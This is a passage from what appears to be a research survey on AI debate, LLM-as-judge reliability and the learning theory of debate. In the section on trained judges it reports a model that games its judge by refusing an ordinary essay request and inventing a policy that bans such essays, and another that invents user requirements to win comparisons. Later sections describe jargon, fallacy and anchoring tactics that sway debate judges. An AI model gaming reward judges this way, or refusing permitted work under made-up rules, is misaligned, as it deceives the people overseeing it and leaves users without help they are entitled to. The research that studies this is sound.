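Records of people changing their minds are a possible substitute. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) tries to detect persuasiveness in discussions on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. These discussions contain real replies to real arguments, but whether a reply changes someone's mind doesn't establish whether it is sound. For example, in a programming case from Gould and colleagues, a judge correctly rejected a faulty program because of a counterexample that contained an arithmetic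 error.

Mathematics allows more reliable labels, because researchers can deliberately damage a good solution and know what is wrong with it. Sun, Yeo and colleagues did this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026). They removed a necessary premise from the problem, deleted a step, shuffled the steps, or replaced the reasoning with a circular argument. They left the final answer correct, so a grader that only solved the problem itself and compared answers would miss every flaw. They then asked nine models to grade the solutions.

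All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they were much worse at noticing flaws in solutions. Claude Fable 5 did best, marking down 83.4% of the flawed solutions, while GPT-5 marked down only 51.6%. When the final answer was also wrong, every model caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions.

In a similar test, 195 people solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions. Sun and colleagues conclude that people have a much smaller gap between producing and evaluating reasoning than models do. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they saw only primary-school word problems, while the models also graded harder mathematics and did worse on it. People also did little better than chance when a step was missing.

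Some of the models' mistakes may be disagreements about how strictly to mark. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution is full of invented principles, but it also includes the statement that 20 is the only number that makes 60 when added to its double. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. Sun and colleagues count this as an error because the solution gives the answer without deriving it, though a lenient teacher might accept the explanation.

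Their other experiments suggest that lenient marking doesn't explain everything. They took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and added one to the final answer without changing the reasoning. Between 50% and 87% of the verdicts changed. They got similar results when they left the text unchanged and replaced only the model's internal activity at the position of the answer with activity recorded from the wrong-answer version. A correct answer therefore made the models more likely to accept bad reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Really Judge?*, likewise argue that a model that can produce right answers can't necessarily tell valid reasoning from plausible mistakes.

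This matters most for disputes in which the reasoning counts as well as the answer, such as whether a study supports its conclusion. A judge working alone might approve the study because it already believes the conclusion. If a critic named the missing step, the judge might recognise a gap it had overlooked. Sun and colleagues didn't test this, but it would be easy to add critiques to their solutions. Half could name the real flaw and half invent one, with labels to distinguish them. That would also provide the missing training data for recognising a successful objection, at least in mathematics.

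### Which conclusion survives all the attacks

A judge that knows which objections count against the arguments they target still has to combine those objections. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a precise way to do this. His argumentation frameworks leave out the content of the arguments and include only a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which.

Take three arguments from the bridge dispute.

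- A is Ana's case that the flood closed the bridge.
- B is Ben's objection that the closure order mentions cracks in the pier but not the river.
- C is Ana's reply that floodwater washed away the gravel under the pier and made it crack.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. A set of arguments defends an argument if it contains an attack on each of that argument's attackers. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), which uses such frameworks to help language models make decisions, writes Γ(S) for everything that a set S defends. The procedure starts with the empty set and applies Γ until nothing changes:

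1. E₀ = ∅, since the judge has accepted nothing yet.
2. E₁ = Γ(E₀) = {C}, because nothing attacks C and it needs no defence.
3. E₂ = Γ(E₁) = {A, C}, because A's only attacker is B, and C attacks B.
4. E₃ = {A, C} again, so the procedure stops.

The result is the grounded extension, the most cautious set of arguments that a judge can accept under Dung's rules. C has reinstated A. If the judge never hears Ana's reply, C, the grounded extension becomes {B} and Ben wins.

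The example also shows that these rules are not enough by themselves, because the judge must first decide which objections deserve to count as attacks. If every speech counts as an attack on the one before it, the last speech always survives because nobody has answered it, and the opening survives only if the number of speeches is odd. A judge applying the rules would then favour Alice after a solution, critique and reply, but would favour Bob if he spoke again, even if he was bluffing.

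If an engineer reports that the pier was sound and an inspector reports that it was cracked, the two reports attack each other. Nothing is free from attack, so the grounded extension is empty and the judge accepts neither report. Dung's less cautious "preferred" rule gives two outcomes, one containing each report. Each report is credulously acceptable, meaning that it belongs to at least one outcome, but neither is sceptically acceptable, which would require it to belong to both. An argument that the engineer never visited the pier would break the tie by attacking only the engineer's report.

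Language models don't easily leave such questions open. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions on which people disagree, such as moral dilemmas and unsolved scientific problems. The models often stayed neutral when they answered directly, but tended to take a side as judges or debaters, even though neutrality was always an option. As judges, they also tended to keep their initial position whichever models were debating. The verdict format matters too. One prompt used by Elasky and colleagues let the judge call both debaters' solutions incorrect, but required a verdict on each with at least 50% confidence.

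### Neural networks that resolve a given graph

A computer can find a grounded extension quickly, but most questions about preferred extensions are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, so no known method is fast on every large framework. This gave researchers a reason to test whether a neural network could learn to predict the answers.

In 2019, Kuhlmann and Thimm trained a network to predict which arguments were credulously acceptable in a single pass over the graph. *Deep Learning for Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Craandijk and Bex, 2020) reports that the network's average accuracy across accepted and rejected arguments was only about 61%.

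Craandijk and Bex instead had their network pass messages along the attacks for 32 rounds. Each argument starts with the same internal description, and in every round the network updates it using messages from the arguments it attacks and those that attack it. After the last round, the network predicts whether each argument is acceptable. They trained it on a million artificial frameworks of 5 to 25 arguments, using correct answers from an exact solver.

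Across several versions of the task, the network's predictions on new frameworks had a Matthews correlation coefficient between 0.997 and 1, where 1 is perfect. The coefficient is more informative than accuracy here because the grounded rule accepted fewer than five of every 25 arguments in the test frameworks, so a network that rejected everything would have been about 81% accurate. The trained network also worked on frameworks of 200 arguments, eight times larger than any it had trained on, although it needed more rounds for the harder questions.

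The network seems to have learned the actual procedure for computing the grounded extension. It first accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, then rejects whatever they attack, then accepts any argument once it has rejected all of its attackers. Before it has enough information, it predicts that an argument with many attackers will be rejected. That prediction is reasonable for random frameworks but would be dangerous in a debate, where a debater can easily produce ten weak objections. Stopping the network early would leave it relying on that prediction.

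### Getting the graph out of the prose

A debate judge gets speeches, so it has to work out what each speaker claims, which claim each objection targets, and whether the objection succeeds. In some systems, a language model writes down the arguments and the links between them, and a fixed rule computes the result. The rule can't correct a mistake in the links. For example, if the model omits the link between Ben's objection and Ana's reply that answers it, the result will favor Ben even if the rule works perfectly.

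These mistakes add up. If a model identifies each link correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all the links right in only about 35% of debates with ten links. Some errors won't affect the conclusion, but a single missing link in a chain of replies can reverse it.

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei and colleagues (2025) tested both steps at once. They gave language models the text of debates, but not the underlying graph, and asked them to rank the arguments. They compared the models' rankings with those of QuAD, a formal method that gives each argument a score instead of accepting or rejecting it.

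QuAD lowers an argument's starting score according to the strength of its attacker. An argument that starts at s and faces one attacker with a score of t ends at s × (1 − t). If A, B and C all start at 0.5, C keeps its 0.5, B falls to 0.25 and A falls to 0.375. Ana's opening finishes above Ben's objection, but her reply restores only part of the score the opening lost. Support can also raise an argument's score.

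The models' rankings agreed moderately with QuAD's, but less so when the debates were longer or the researchers disrupted their order. More elaborate prompts helped by making the models less sensitive to an argument's length and position. The result is consistent with language models interpreting argument structure imperfectly, but a ranking alone can't show whether a model misread the links between arguments or combined them badly. Giving the same models the correct graph would help distinguish these errors. Craandijk and Bex's results suggest that combining the links need not be an obstacle, given suitable training.

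### Conflicts that a stated preference decides

BoardgameQA, a dataset by Kazemi and colleagues, tests whether models can resolve conflicts more like the one between the engineer and the inspector. Each problem gives some facts, some rules that may contradict each other, and a statement of which rule takes priority. The model has to say whether a conclusion is proved, disproved or unknown. Kazemi and colleagues found that models did worse as conflict increased.

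*AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* (2025) describes a four-week project by one person. In one of its examples, the question is whether a mermaid reveals a secret to a llama. A dove is in Ankara, and under one rule, a dove in Turkey takes over the emperor of the mouse. It then follows from Rule 1 that the mermaid doesn't reveal the secret. Under Rule 4, which has priority over Rule 1, an animal does reveal the secret if it builds no power plant and negotiates a deal with the woodpecker.

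The write-up gives the answer as "proved", when it should be "disproved". Rule 4 has priority over Rule 1, but it requires the mermaid to have made a deal with the woodpecker. The write-up lists no such deal, so Rule 1 should apply instead. A useful critique would point out this missing condition, because repeating either rule or their order of priority wouldn't show which rule applies.

The project compared models' own answers to 120 of these problems with the verdicts they gave after reading debates. Each debate ran twice, with the speakers' positions swapped the second time. These are the results for debates between two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

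| Judge | Correct without debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.8% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 (81 debates only) | 64.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.8% | 50.8% |

The write-up treats the improvements as evidence that debate helps weaker models with conflicting information. However, the comparison favors debate, because the models chose between three answers without a debate, but each debate defended only two of them, one of which was right. When neither debater defended the right answer, the judges were never correct, so they apparently always sided with one of the debaters. Random guessing would therefore have scored about 33% without debate and 50% with it. This difference probably explains much of Haiku's gain, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did no better with debate than random guessing.

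The design would cause more trouble in training. The debater with the wrong answer always defended "disproved" when the right answer was "proved", "unknown" when it was "disproved", and "proved" when it was "unknown". A judge trained on these debates could learn to infer the right answer from the pair of positions without considering the arguments.

The project also reviewed 37 debates that Haiku judged correctly and Sonnet didn't. In 18 of them, Sonnet gave too much weight to which rule had priority, even when the rules didn't conflict. In 11, it rejected a valid argument because the debater hadn't quoted every step. Both are mistakes in resolving arguments the judge had already seen. A debater could correct the first kind by explaining that the priority was irrelevant, but only if the judge revealed its reasoning before the debate ended.

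### Learning from two rival solutions

Models can also learn to resolve disagreements by practising on their own. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight solutions to a mathematics problem, then picked one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model read the pair in random order and wrote a new solution. It earned a reward for each correct answer, in both the original solutions and the new one. The two solutions it reads are independent arguments, so the model has to find the flaw in the worse one itself.

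Liu, Chen and colleagues then had five copies of each trained model answer the same problems, read each other's solutions and answer again. The table shows the average accuracy of the copies' majority vote on four sets of competition math problems.

| Model | Training | Before reading the others | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| | Self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% |
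| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| | Self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| | Self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Reading the other solutions made almost no difference after ordinary training, but after self-debate training it helped all three models, and the largest model gained 4.9 points. Part of the improvement came from the models getting better at mathematics, since their accuracy also rose before they read any other solutions. The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain because self-debate training generated up to twice as many solutions per step as ordinary training, and two of the four test sets have only 30 problems each.

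Liu, Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model of belief. Suppose a copy spreads 10 units of belief over the possible answers, with 5 on the right one. It reads four other solutions, two of them right, and adds one unit for each. The right answer still has half of the total (7 out of 14), so counting votes has not helped. Now suppose the copy also examines the solutions and adds two more units, 1.5 of them to the right answer. The right answer's share rises to 8.5 out of 16, or 53%. They call this ability to favour the right solution "private critique", and they intend self-debate training to strengthen it.

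In this model, each further round helps less, because the same two units make less difference as the total weight grows. The copies' answers also become more alike, so a majority vote among them helps less. On most of the test sets, accuracy did rise in the early rounds and later fall.

Without such training, discussion can make judgments less reliable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found this in a system where several judge models debate their verdicts. It suggests that a persuasive model can sway a more accurate one, and that the other models may accept an early argument and never re-examine it.

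Self-debate training gives some support to the idea that comparing independent arguments can replace rebuttal, but doesn't prove it. The trained model could try to solve each problem itself and learned from problems with known answers, whereas a debate judge is useful mainly when it can't solve the problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues also never gave the model solutions that included critiques of each other, so the results don't show whether critiques would have helped it more.

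### Trained judges that models still learn to fool

A judge that finds flaws well on a fixed test must also find them while another model is being trained to get high scores from it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests such as essays and advice. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a reference judge and trained smaller judges to copy its scores. Some small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training another model, and the reference judge checked the results.

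| Judge used for training | Agreement with the reference judge | What the reference judge's scores did as training went on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, taught to reason by rewards alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-4B, taught from the reference judge's own reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The three judges had almost equal scores, and the one that seemed to work best in training scored lowest. A test on fixed examples is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a judge will remain when a model is training against it.

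The apparent success in the last row came from deception. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4B judge refused. It marked the response as finished, added a note praising the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned such essays. The reference judge gave responses like this high scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues read 100 responses and found the same strategy throughout. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target this strategy didn't stop it.

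The strategy also fooled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The small judge may have learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, and other language models seem to share some of those weaknesses.

In another experiment, the judge compared two responses and chose the better one, which is close to judging two independent arguments. It agreed with the reference judge on 94.8% of test pairs. The model trained with this judge learned to invent requirements that the user had not stated but that its own response met. When GPT-4.1 later compared such a response with a rival's, it tended to treat the invented requirements as genuine and mark the rival down for ignoring them. Kenton and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that a judge comparing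 two separate solutions was easier to exploit than one reading a single solution.

An opponent who could reply could say in one sentence that the user never asked for those things. This might not sway the judge, since warnings in its instructions had failed against the earlier trick. But the reply would identify the invented requirement in a particular response, which gives the judge something more specific to check than a general warning does.

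None of these studies directly tests whether a trained judge can replace explicit rebuttal. An experimenter could give a trained judge only the two opening arguments and an untrained judge the full exchange, on the same questions. Testing each judge on the other's material as well would show whether training makes replies less valuable or helps the judge use them. The experimenter would then have to train debaters against each judge and measure its accuracy again, because a judge that finds the flaws in ordinary arguments may still miss flaws that debaters learn to hide from it.

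## Mathematical limits on learning from debate verdicts

Debaters in training have to learn what their judge accepts, usually from verdicts alone. The complexity argument for debate assumes that debaters already know how the judge decides. In November 2026, Lechner and colleagues dropped that assumption and asked how many wrong answers debaters must give before they learn the right ones. The number depends on whether the debaters oppose each other, and it can grow quickly if the judge makes errors.

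### Verdicts without answers

Lechner and colleagues treat debate as online learning, in which a learner answers questions one at a time and theorists count its wrong answers in the worst case. Each round has four steps:

1. The environment poses a question, x.
2. Alice, the proposer, gives an answer, ŷ, which is either 0 ("no") or 1 ("yes").
3. Alice makes an argument and Bob, the responder, replies. They continue for a fixed number of exchanges.
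4. The judge announces a verdict, which is also 0 or 1.

Nobody ever tells the debaters the true answer.

The judge is a *verifier* v, a fixed rule that turns a question and the arguments about it into a verdict. A *hypothesis* h is a rule that assigns an answer to every question, and the true hypothesis assigns the right answers. A *mistake* is a round in which Alice's answer is wrong (ŷ ≠ h(x)), regardless of the verdict.

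In a debate with one exchange, where Alice argues p and Bob replies r, the verifier fits the hypothesis if, for every question x,

∃p ∀r v(x, p, r) = h(x),

and no p can force the opposite verdict in the same way. In words, Alice has an argument that secures the right verdict whatever Bob replies, but she has none that secures the wrong one. Longer debates extend this formula as in the complexity argument. If Alice argues badly and Bob replies badly, the verdict can still be wrong.

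The debaters know a set of possible verifiers that includes the real one, but they don't know which it is. If they knew, they could work out every answer.

### What the responder should aim for

In earlier theory, Alice loses a round when the verdict differs from her answer, and Bob loses when it matches. Each debater looks for the strategy with the fewest losses in the worst case. Bob's worst case is an Alice who always gives the right answer with an argument he can't refute. He then loses every round whatever he says, so by this standard never objecting is as good as any other strategy.

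Lechner and colleagues show the harm with an example in which the same question comes up every round. Alice has two arguments. With one, the judge reaches the right verdict, and with the other, the judge adopts the answer Bob's reply supports. Alice doesn't know the right answer or which argument is which. She picks one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random, keeps it while she wins, and tries another when she loses.

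Suppose Bob always endorses Alice's answer. Alice has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If she does, she wins every round and never changes her mind. Over 1,000 rounds, the pair make at least 250 mistakes and Alice loses at most 1.5 rounds, both on average.

A better goal for Bob is to minimise his *regret*, which is the number of rounds he lost minus the number he could not have won. If Bob always objects, he has no regret here. Alice then loses with every combination except the right one, so on average she finds it after 1.5 losses and the pair make at most 1.5 mistakes.

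If the judge makes no errors, the number of mistakes is at most Alice's losses plus Bob's regret. Suppose that in 70 of 100 rounds, Alice gives the right answer with arguments Bob can't refute. She loses 20 rounds and he loses 80, which is 10 more than he had to, so his regret is 10. They have made at most 30 mistakes, because none can occur in the 70 rounds where Bob can't refute Alice's arguments.

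Ordinary training probably wouldn't produce the Bob who always agrees. A critic in training faces an actual Alice, and her only argument determines whether he can still win the round before he replies. Subtracting the unwinnable rounds therefore doesn't change which reply is best. The example is a stronger argument against minimizing worst-case loss than against rewarding a critic for winning.

### Opponents and partners

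Even regret can be a poor goal. In another construction, the judge always answers one special question correctly, whatever the debaters argue, but the debaters don't know the answer. The answer to every other question is "no", and the debaters know this. But on those questions, Alice must guess which of two arguments will stop Bob from winning, and her earlier guesses don't help with a new question. Against a hostile Bob, she can't avoid losing half of these rounds on average.

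Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They answer "no" to all the ordinary questions and copy the judge's first verdict on the special one.

Now suppose Alice and Bob are opponents, and Alice makes a new guess each time the special question comes up. She still loses at most half of all rounds on average, which is the best anyone can guarantee in this game. But if the environment presents only the special question, she is wrong about 500 times in 1,000 rounds.

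The proof by Lechner and colleagues shows that opposing debaters in cases like this can minimise worst-case regret and still fail to learn. It doesn't support their description of learning as impossible, because an opposing Alice could also copy the first verdict on the special question. Her worst-case regret would be just as low, and she would make at most one mistake. A stricter goal than minimising worst-case regret might rule the failure out.

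The comparison also favours cooperation by design, because cooperating debaters can use any pair of strategies that opponents could use. Their best result is therefore never worse than the result opponents reach.

### Repeated games with a fixed payoff

Two earlier models also treat debate as something players learn by repetition. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the debaters play the same game many times, and a fixed table gives each player's reward for every pair of speeches. The table is far too large for the debaters to try every speech, because a 1,000-bit message has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

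Chen and colleagues assume that each player has an "oracle", which might be an AI model, that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Exact best replies aren't enough for efficient learning in general, but adding random noise to the feedback makes it possible. A player's total regret over T rounds, meaning how much less reward it earns than the best single speech would have earned, then grows only like √(T ln N), where N is the number of possible speeches. For 1,000-bit messages, a million rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, that is about 0.03 per round, ignoring constants.

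*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) adds the assumption that a small, unknown set of speeches always earns more than the rest, as grammatical sentences might. It gives a method whose regret, under a stricter definition, depends on the size of that set rather than the number of possible speeches.

In both models, play settles into an equilibrium, in which neither debater can gain by switching strategy in certain ways. The equilibrium gives the right answer only if the table rewards right answers. If a judge prefers long speeches, the table includes that preference, and debaters who learn well will write long speeches. These debaters also don't have to infer the judge's rule from single verdicts on new questions, whereas debaters in the model by Lechner and colleagues do. Lechner and colleagues, however, ignore how much computation their model requires, and their ideal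 debaters consider every possible judge and every way the rounds could continue.

### The debate learning dimension

Lechner and colleagues define a *debate learning dimension* to find the fewest mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee. One of their constructions can be illustrated with a program that takes four possible inputs and fails on at most one. The question in every round is whether this same program is faulty. Each debater names an input, and the judge runs the program on both and announces "faulty" if either run fails. There are five possible verifiers, one for a sound program and one for each input that might fail.

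A debate tree maps how the rounds could go. Each node holds a question and the latest verdict. Each branch from a node is a possible next move by the debaters, made up of one of two answers, plus one of four inputs from each debater, so each node has 32 branches. The environment chooses the verdict at the end of every branch, but each path must be consistent with at least one possible verifier.

Suppose the debaters name inputs 1 and 2 in the first round, receive the verdict "sound", and then name inputs 3 and 4. The environment can pick whichever second verdict makes their two answers look worse.

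| First answer | Second answer | Worst second verdict | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Faulty | 2 |
| Sound | Faulty | Either | 1 |
| Faulty | Sound | Either | 1 |
| Faulty | Faulty | Sound | 2 |

The debaters can hold the damage to one mistake by changing their answer, so the depth of this tree is 1. The dimension is the greatest depth of any tree:

dimension = max over trees, min over paths, max over remaining hypotheses, of the number of mistakes.

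The dimension is 1 in this example. Lechner and colleagues prove that, if the judge makes no errors, the dimension equals the lowest limit on mistakes that deterministic cooperating debaters can guarantee.

The tree has to record earlier answers because the debaters don't find out whether the first answer was right until the second verdict. If they learned the truth after each round, they would make at most one mistake, regardless of the number of inputs. Without that feedback, a program with 4d inputs takes 2d rounds to test and has dimension d, so 20 inputs give a dimension of 5.

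The dimension can greatly overstate the difficulty of learning for debaters who choose their arguments at random. In another of the paper's examples, every question has the same unknown answer. Each debater has two arguments, and on each question, one of the four possible pairs of arguments misleads the judge. If the debaters are deterministic, the environment can always make their chosen pair the misleading one, so they never learn anything and the dimension is infinite. If they choose at random, each verdict has a three-quarters chance of being right. By following the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they debate. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so this exception could matter in practice.

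### The cost of wrong verdicts

The results so far assume that every verdict follows the verifier. Lechner and colleagues also consider the case where the environment can corrupt up to k verdicts. They show that for every constant d above 1, there are problems where the best debaters make at most d mistakes with a reliable judge, but k corrupted verdicts force on the order of dk mistakes.

The program with 20 inputs has d = 5. Let k = 20, and suppose the judge overlooks the fault the first 20 times the debaters name the input that triggers it. The debaters then have to name each input 21 times to rule it out, which takes 420 tests, or 210 rounds at two tests per round. After 209 rounds, at least one input is still in doubt, so either answer could be true. Deterministic debaters must have given one of the two answers at least 105 times, and the environment can make that answer wrong. Twenty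 bad verdicts therefore raise the worst case from 5 mistakes to at least 105. Randomising reduces this number but leaves it on the order of dk.

Ordinary online learners, which see a label after every answer, tolerate wrong labels much better. They can limit their mistakes to k + O(√(kL) + L), where L is the Littlestone dimension, their equivalent of d.

| Setting | Growth in mistakes | With d or L = 5, k = 20 and omitted constants set to 1 |
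|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online learning | k + √(kL) + L | 35 |
| Learning from debate, hardest problems | dk | 100 |

The figures 35 and 100 illustrate how the totals grow. They aren't predictions, because the real constants could change both. The two dimensions also measure different things, and L would be only 1 for the program question. If 2% of labels are wrong, an ordinary learner's error rate eventually approaches 2%, but in debate it can stay several times higher. With 20 inputs and 100 corrupted verdicts in 1,009 rounds (about 10%), deterministic debaters can be wrong half the time, no better than chance.

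Cooperating debaters can at least keep their mistakes to the order of dk if they know k in advance. They run 4k copies of the best strategy, answer with the majority, and let one randomly chosen copy conduct each debate and learn from the verdict. With k = 20, bad verdicts can mislead at most 20 of the 80 copies. Whenever the majority is wrong, the chosen copy has at least a one in four chance of being both wrong and uncorrupted, which uses up one of the five mistakes it can make. The average total is therefore at most 4 × 80 × 5 = 1,600 mistakes. This is far above 105, but it grows at the same rate.

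### Errors that point the same way

The 20 bad verdicts are so damaging because they occur in exactly the rounds that would have revealed the fault. If the judge instead missed the fault at random 10% of the time and never reported a false one, naming each input three times would cut the chance of missing it to 1 in 1,000. Buhl and colleagues rely on this difference in their safety case. They expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by human biases.

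Random errors average out only if enough verdicts remain correct. In the example with misleading pairs of arguments, three-quarters of the verdicts are correct. If the environment makes the verdicts wrong in a random third of the rounds, the share of correct verdicts falls to half, and the debaters can learn nothing from the verdicts.

Real judges do make systematic errors. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing designed to anchor the judge. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was defending the true culprit or an innocent suspect.

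Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches in these debates but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttals responded to the original arguments and never addressed the manipulation. They also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six language models. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of manipulation when an opponent can notice and answer it.

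Adding more judges doesn't remove errors they share. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they are all wrong about the same cases, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) makes this point about shared biases, according to Carro and colleagues. It also argues that a judge has to withstand the worst claims a debater could find, so good average accuracy isn't enough.

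Carro and colleagues found some support for the first point. When they assigned false beliefs to most members of a panel of identical models, voting preserved the error, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% among seven judges drawn from different models, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% among seven copies of one model. The judges in the mixed panels were also assigned different personas, so the variety of models may not explain the difference.

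Another approach is to expect some errors and allow only arguments that survive them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a protocol in which the opponent may rewrite a small fraction of the judge's answers. An argument that depends on a few particular answers would then lose, much as an unstable argument does in prover-estimator debate.

### Refutation in good faith

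Cooperating debaters still need objections, which Bob raises to help the judge reach the right verdict, whichever answer that favours. In the program example, an opposing Bob who hears Alice say "faulty" wants the verdict "sound", so he names an input that has already passed. A cooperating Bob names one that nobody has tested. An opposing Alice who says "sound" has the same reason to waste her turn. With 20 inputs and a reliable judge, opponents who do this need 19 rounds to test them all and partners need 10, so refuting to win slows learning here but doesn't prevent it.

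Lechner and colleagues conclude that training cooperating agents may be a promising and neglected approach. Their results cover the hardest cases with two possible answers. They didn't test language models or estimate d for any real judge, so a developer can't use the theory to predict how much a particular judge's errors will impair learning.

It also leaves open how to get debaters to cooperate honestly. The theory assumes that they want to minimise mistakes, but a trainer who sees only verdicts can't reward them for that. If the trainer rewarded both debaters whenever the judge agreed with Alice, Bob could do well by endorsing everything she said, and both might be rewarded every round for a wrong answer. Such a scheme removes an opponent's incentive to expose mistakes, as does the protocol in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that lets consultants concede,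 though that incentive can also lead to judge hacking.

A trainer can reward good-faith refutation directly on questions with known answers. But when Kenton and colleagues tried something close to this, Bob was slow to learn to convince the judge.
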